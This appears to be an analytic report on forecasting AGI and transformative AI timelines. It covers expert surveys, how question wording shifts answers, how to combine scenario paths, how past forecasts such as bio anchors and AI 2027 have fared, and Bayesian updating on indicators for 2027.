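| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
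| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | 2032 |

The 2047 date is also conditional on science continuing without major disruption. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Metaculus tests include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person, the assembly of a model car, and exams in general knowledge and programming. A system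 could pass all of these tests and still be unable to do many jobs.

The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The same panel compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank higher, with the rise of humans. Of these figures, their 35% total is the closest to a probability of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. It is much higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's answers imply. The two figures are compatible if AI can transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI, though comparing an average with a median may explain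 part of the difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, in which 69 economists and several other groups assigned probabilities to whole scenarios. The economists gave a 14% chance that 2030 would most closely match a rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive. They gave 47% to a moderate scenario, in which AI runs research laboratories semi-autonomously and does coding tasks that take a person five days, and the remaining 39% to slow progress. AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

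### How wording changes the answer

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the forecast date for every task, yet in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but this can't explain the gap, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

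Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap. Before participants gave a date for all occupations, they had to consider four particular ones, including surgeon, and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue undisturbed, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap.

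The format of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the participants named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Since the format alone can double the time, neither 2047 nor 2042 is very reliable as a date. The five-year shift between the two surveys is more reliable because AI Impacts repeated the questions, and it suggests that researchers have become more optimistic about AI's progress.

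The people who write a question can also misinterpret the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of members would say, in 2030, that each of three scenarios best matched the world. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after critics objected. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, and that most of the others will choose moderate progress, may still think the rapid scenario has almost no chance.

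The word "AGI" is just as unreliable. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, 22% of whom said that AGI already exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample was small, but the result is plausible because "a wide range" is far easier to satisfy than "every occupation".

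### Why a detailed story is less likely than its outline

A path or story becomes less likely with each step added to it. If it has ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A story's outline, such as "AI takes over AI research and then transforms the economy", is more likely than the full story because it also covers versions with different details.

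Details can make a story feel more likely, though, because they make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also suspend relations that year. The second group gave a higher probability, even though any future with both events is also one in which relations are suspended.

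The opposite mistake is to treat a story's low probability as the probability of its outcome. In the ten-step example, there is a 65% chance that at least one step fails. If AI still transforms society in 40% of those cases, the total chance of transformation is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 61%.

Dividing an event into steps can also make it look too unlikely if forecasters forget that each success is evidence about the next step. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump, who went on to win it, about a 2% chance, which is what six successive 50% chances give. But a candidate who has survived five stages is evidently strong, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

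Scenario writers reply that a story such as *AI 2027* is an example of a class of futures, and that writing it out exposes the weak steps. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an exercise in which each participant wrote a five-stage story from the present to superintelligence. The organisers argue that people who try this may discover that they can't make an abstract belief concrete, or that two of their beliefs contradict each other. Participants then read each other's stories and estimated when superintelligence would arrive if the story came true up to a given stage. Making such estimates for *AI 2027* would draw attention to the step at which AI acquires research taste.

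The reply is a convincing defence of writing detailed scenarios, but a class of scenarios needs boundaries before anyone can give it a probability. Scenario writers would have to state which features matter, for example that AI takes over AI research before 2030 and that its developer loses control of it. Otherwise, they could claim success in almost any future with fast AI progress, and critics could reject the forecast over any wrong detail.

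### How to add up several paths

To find the total chance of transformative AI, a forecaster can divide the future into paths that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. The forecaster gives each path a weight, multiplies it by the chance of transformative AI on that path, and adds the results:

total chance = Σ (weight of path × chance of transformative AI on that path)

Two questions, asked in order, can assign every future to exactly one row of the table. The first is whether automating AI research at least doubles the speed of AI progress by 2032. The second, asked only if the answer is no, is whether present methods continue to improve at half their current speed or faster. The numbers are only illustrative.

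| Path | Weight | Chance of transformative AI by 2040 on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automation at least doubles the speed of progress | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| No such speed-up, but present methods keep improving | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| Progress with present methods falls below half its current speed | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| *Total* | 100% | | 41% |

Without such a division, a forecaster can easily count the same future twice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that scaling leads to transformative AI and a 25% chance that AI research automation does. In many futures, scaled-up models automate the research, so both descriptions apply. If the chance that both apply is 20%, the chance that at least one applies is 30 + 25 − 20 = 35%, rather than 55%.

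Readers can make the same error with published figures. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 categories of AI risk. They judged that, without further safety measures, 18 of the categories each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding those 18 figures would give over 180%, and the researchers warn against combining them because the categories overlap.

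The economists' three scenarios avoid the problem, since only one of them can match 2030 most closely. But the best match may still be a poor one, so the 14% for the rapid scenario is not the chance that everything in it will happen.

### Why informed people disagree

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to what present methods can reach, how fast AI spreads, and how fast its capabilities improve once it matches people. A forecaster who doubts present methods would move probability to the last path in the previous table, while one who expects fast improvement would move it to the first. A forecaster who doubts that AI will spread quickly would lower the chance of transformation on every path. Forecasters could therefore start from the same table and reach very different totals.

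| Forecaster | Change to the table | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts present methods | Weights of 10%, 30% and 60% | 26% |
| Expects AI to speed up its own research | Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 54% |
| Expects slow adoption | Half the chance on every path | 20.5% |

The first and third forecasters have similar totals, but different evidence would change their minds. The first should revise their estimate if AI systems get better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, while the third would wait for signs that companies were reorganising their work around AI.

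In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. The dispute is partly about what counts as a breakthrough and partly about whether skills learned on problems with checkable answers carry over to other work.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts AI's capability and its use separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will then take less than ten years for AI to do half of them. Medians don't add exactly, but together these suggest that AI will be doing half of those jobs in the 2040s, later than a reader might expect from the first forecast alone.

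Economists expect much smaller effects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that even in the rapid scenario, the median economist predicted annual growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary of the study, according to which disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variance. Even if all the economists agreed about what AI could do in 2030, they would still be very uncertain about its effect on the economy.

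Many researchers are unsure how fast capabilities will climb. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median participant gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median participant gave only a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance that it would be after thirty years.

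Much of the gap between Metaculus's forecast of 2032 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 comes from their definitions, since passing a few tests is easier than outperforming strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. Wording probably also accounts for most of the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The shift from 2047 to 2042 probably reflects new evidence, because researchers answered the same question after another year of progress. The three disagreements are also mainly about evidence, although a difference in definitions can go unnoticed if one person is predicting capability and the other transformation.

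Conditional questions can help to separate disagreement about whether a development will happen from disagreement about its consequences. In its study of faster AI progress, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI. Suppose two people agree on how fast progress would be if AI did most AI research, but disagree about whether AI will soon do that research. New measurements could settle their dispute. If they also disagree about how fast progress would then be, the same measurements might not reduce their overall disagreement.

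## How have past scenarios fared, and what would show which path is under way?

Several AI forecasts and scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. Most underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while *AI 2027* has so far overestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters can use this record to decide how much to trust their current probabilities, then shift probability from one path to another as new evidence arrives.

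### Three early forecasts

#### Chess

In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend, which reached the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among AI forecasts, most of which had not been very effective. Chess was unusually easy to forecast because, unlike human-level AI, it had an accepted measure of skill. It also had thirty years of data and a target only two years away.

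#### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put transformative AI at about 2050, depended on how fast "effective compute" would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data from Epoch AI. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow only about 30% a year, and it roughly tripled each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If a trillionfold increase is needed, it would take about 12 years at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one.

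Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, but later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. She had warned that she spent less time on the rate of algorithmic progress than on any other input. Even so, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, had criticised the model as overconfident because it used fixed values for such inputs.

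Scott Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. There is good evidence that the input was wrong, but it is too early to rule out that date. Transformative AI has not arrived, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give a median forecast of 2050 for their strict definition of AGI.

#### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten that he had got nearly everything right. The post predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

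Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, so he was not an independent judge. People also remember the post because it did well, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such scenarios usually are.

### How accurate has AI 2027 been?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the pace of events in 2025 with the pace predicted in its *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted, with large differences between measures.

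| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The speed-up of AI research was also well behind the forecast, mainly because the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

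The 65% figure depends on how the grades are combined. The average over individual predictions was 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, so the team preferred to average over categories. It then used the 65% figure to adjust its forecast. In the story, the take-off begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would begin after 21/0.65 = 32 months, in late 2027. The team moved it to mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

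By July 2026, the team thought the pace was "more like 75%". Its August regrading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave 70–90%. Progress may have sped up, but the two gradings don't measure the same thing, because the team had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

The end of 2026 will be a harder test of *AI 2027*. If progress matched the scenario's pace, models would by then have an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of roughly two hours. That was slightly ahead of schedule, but the predicted curve gets much steeper in 2026. Doubling every four months would raise the horizon to only about 12 hours by December. Unless the newest models are far above that trend, the scenario will miss this prediction by a wide margin.

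Progress slower than the story describes is stronger evidence against the story than against its authors' forecasts, because their median forecasts were already later than the story's dates when they published it.

### Surveys and tournaments

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, a reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the median expert predicted about two for 2026.

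A larger tournament in 2022 gives stronger evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI questions, three about benchmarks and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, specialists had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did. All four results reflect the same improvement in language models, so they count as fewer than four independent surprises. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

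People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were much less accurate about the effects of AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

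Some forecasters expected progress much too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and another forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Neither happened. The direction of the errors also varies by subject. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that participants in that earlier tournament underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in compute and publications.

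### Errors of speed, order and kind

A forecaster makes an error of speed by predicting the right event at the wrong time. Cotra made this kind of error about algorithms, and a forecaster can correct it by putting in the right number. When the analyst John Crox replaced the old inputs with Epoch's in a later model of the same type, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Getting the order of events wrong is an error that is harder to correct, because it changes which events could serve as warnings. Frey and Osborne made this error when they ranked restaurant cooks as far easier to automate than software developers. In *AI 2027*, revenue and the speed of research rise together, but actual revenue has kept pace with the scenario while the research speed-up has lagged. Revenue alone is therefore a poor sign that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

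An error of kind means that the expected event doesn't happen, or something different happens instead. The missing wave of propaganda is one example. *AI 2027* also has the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project now counts as a miss. Changing the scenario's speed wouldn't correct this error, and the later contest between two national projects depends on the merger.

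A single pace figure such as 65% therefore hides the most serious errors. It also leaves out the qualitative predictions, most of which the team judged to be on track. Some of these grades were generous. In the story, companies instruct coding agents through workplace chat, and the team accepted "the spirit of the prediction" although it saw little such use. The team published its calculations and listed several misses, so others can check its work. Grades from an outside group, based on a list of predictions fixed in advance, would still be more convincing.

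### Why the record is weak evidence

Few forecasts can be checked yet. By the time of the institute's report, only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and all of those were short-term. Participants who did well on them did not share a view of long-term risks, so their success doesn't show whose view to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule is a sensible starting point for forecasting the next year or two, but it cannot predict the changes in trend that separate the paths.

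Even a short-term prediction can be hard to settle. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed to have failed after AI systems proved a series of theorems, but a closer look showed that the outcome was ambiguous.

Tests also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which the leading models' scores were too close together for the test to rank them well. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. A forecaster could therefore predict a score correctly and still be wrong about the ability the test is meant to measure.

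A forecast can change what it predicts. Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was growing at a steady rate. Chip companies later planned around that rate, and Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A warning can have the opposite effect. If governments read *AI 2027* and prevented the race it describes, the scenario would look wrong because its warning had succeeded. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. This separates technical progress from politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to grade, because the forecasters could attribute a delay to government action.

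### Indicators for the end of 2027

To tell the paths apart, forecasters need measurements that should differ between them. The table compares three cases for 2027, in which AI progress runs at twice its present speed (acceleration), at its present speed (continuation) or at half its present speed (slowdown). The figures extend recent trends and are not forecasts.

| Indicator | Acceleration | Continuation | Slowdown |
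|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the 50% time horizon during 2027 | 64-fold | 8-fold | Less than 3-fold |
| Share of AI research done by AI | More than half | Rising, but less than half | Little change |
| Rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027 | 30 points | 15 points | 7 or 8 points |
| Share of American firms using AI (18% in late 2025) | Rises | Rises | Rises, perhaps more slowly |
| Price of a fixed AI task | Falls 13-fold | Falls 4- to 5-fold | Falls 2- to 3-fold |
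| Spending on training hardware | Grows at least 2.5-fold | Grows about 2.5-fold | Flat if money is short, otherwise still growing |

The time horizon row assumes that horizons now double every four months. The price row assumes that chips improve at the same rate in every case and only the pace of algorithmic progress changes.

The Epoch index and the share of research done by AI are the most useful rows. Time horizons would separate the paths even more clearly, but METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure the longest ones. Sarma and colleagues rate compute and capital spending as highly robust signals of developers' resources. They are less useful for telling the paths apart, because companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them, and much of the spending in 2027 will reflect decisions from 2026.

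A year that matches the middle column would make an early take-off less likely, but acceleration could still begin after 2027.

#### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The software trigger mainly helps distinguish a slowdown from the other two paths. If the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches two working weeks around January 2027. The 80% horizon would reach the same length about ten months later. Continued progress could therefore be enough to meet this trigger by the end of 2027, at least on tidy tasks.

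The research trigger is better evidence of acceleration, although AI could take over research without speeding it up. Outsiders also have to rely on the companies' own figures. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating either trigger as a trip wire for an automatic response, since AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy.

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up coding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that AI could replace human coders once the speed-up reached 20-fold. Twice normal speed is a gain of 1 and 20 times is a gain of 19, so the gain has to double 4.2 times, which takes until about May 2028. If engineers were only 1.04 times as fast, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value,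 the same calculation gives spring 2030. Better measurements of present productivity would therefore narrow the forecast considerably.

Sceptics' predictions need equally clear tests. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027, a claim that is hard to grade without a threshold for "meaningfully".

### How to update between paths

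Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each path after an observation. They multiply each path's current probability by the chance of the observation on that path, then divide each result by the sum of the results. An illustrative observation would be that, by the end of 2027, AI completes real software projects of several weeks with a success rate of at least 80%.

| Path | Before | Chance of the observation | Product | After |
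|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Continuation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Slowdown | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| *Total* | 1.00 | | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The observation nearly rules out a slowdown but leaves acceleration and continuation almost equally likely. If AI fails the test instead, the chances in the third column become 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95. Since success would be evidence for acceleration, failure must be evidence against it, and the probability of acceleration falls to 0.06. Continuation rises slightly to 0.53, and slowdown doubles to 0.40.

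An observation, however impressive, helps a forecaster judge which path is under way only to the extent that it is more likely on some paths than on others. Suppose the forecaster gives three paths probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and the share of firms using AI has a 95% chance of rising on each. If the share rises, multiplying each probability by 0.95 and dividing by the total gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 again. News that AI has become cheaper doesn't help either, unless the price has fallen much more or much less than usual.

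Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If a second coding test measures the same skill as the first but they treat it as independent, the probability they assign to acceleration rises from 0.51 to 0.66, although they have learned almost nothing new. This is a risk with AI benchmarks because scores on many of them rise together.

The calculation also assumes that the list of paths is complete. If an observation has only a 5% chance on every path, Bayes' rule leaves the paths' relative probabilities unchanged, but such an unlikely observation suggests that the list is missing a path. Since past scenarios have been wrong about what kind of development would occur, forecasters should reserve some probability for a path that nobody has described.
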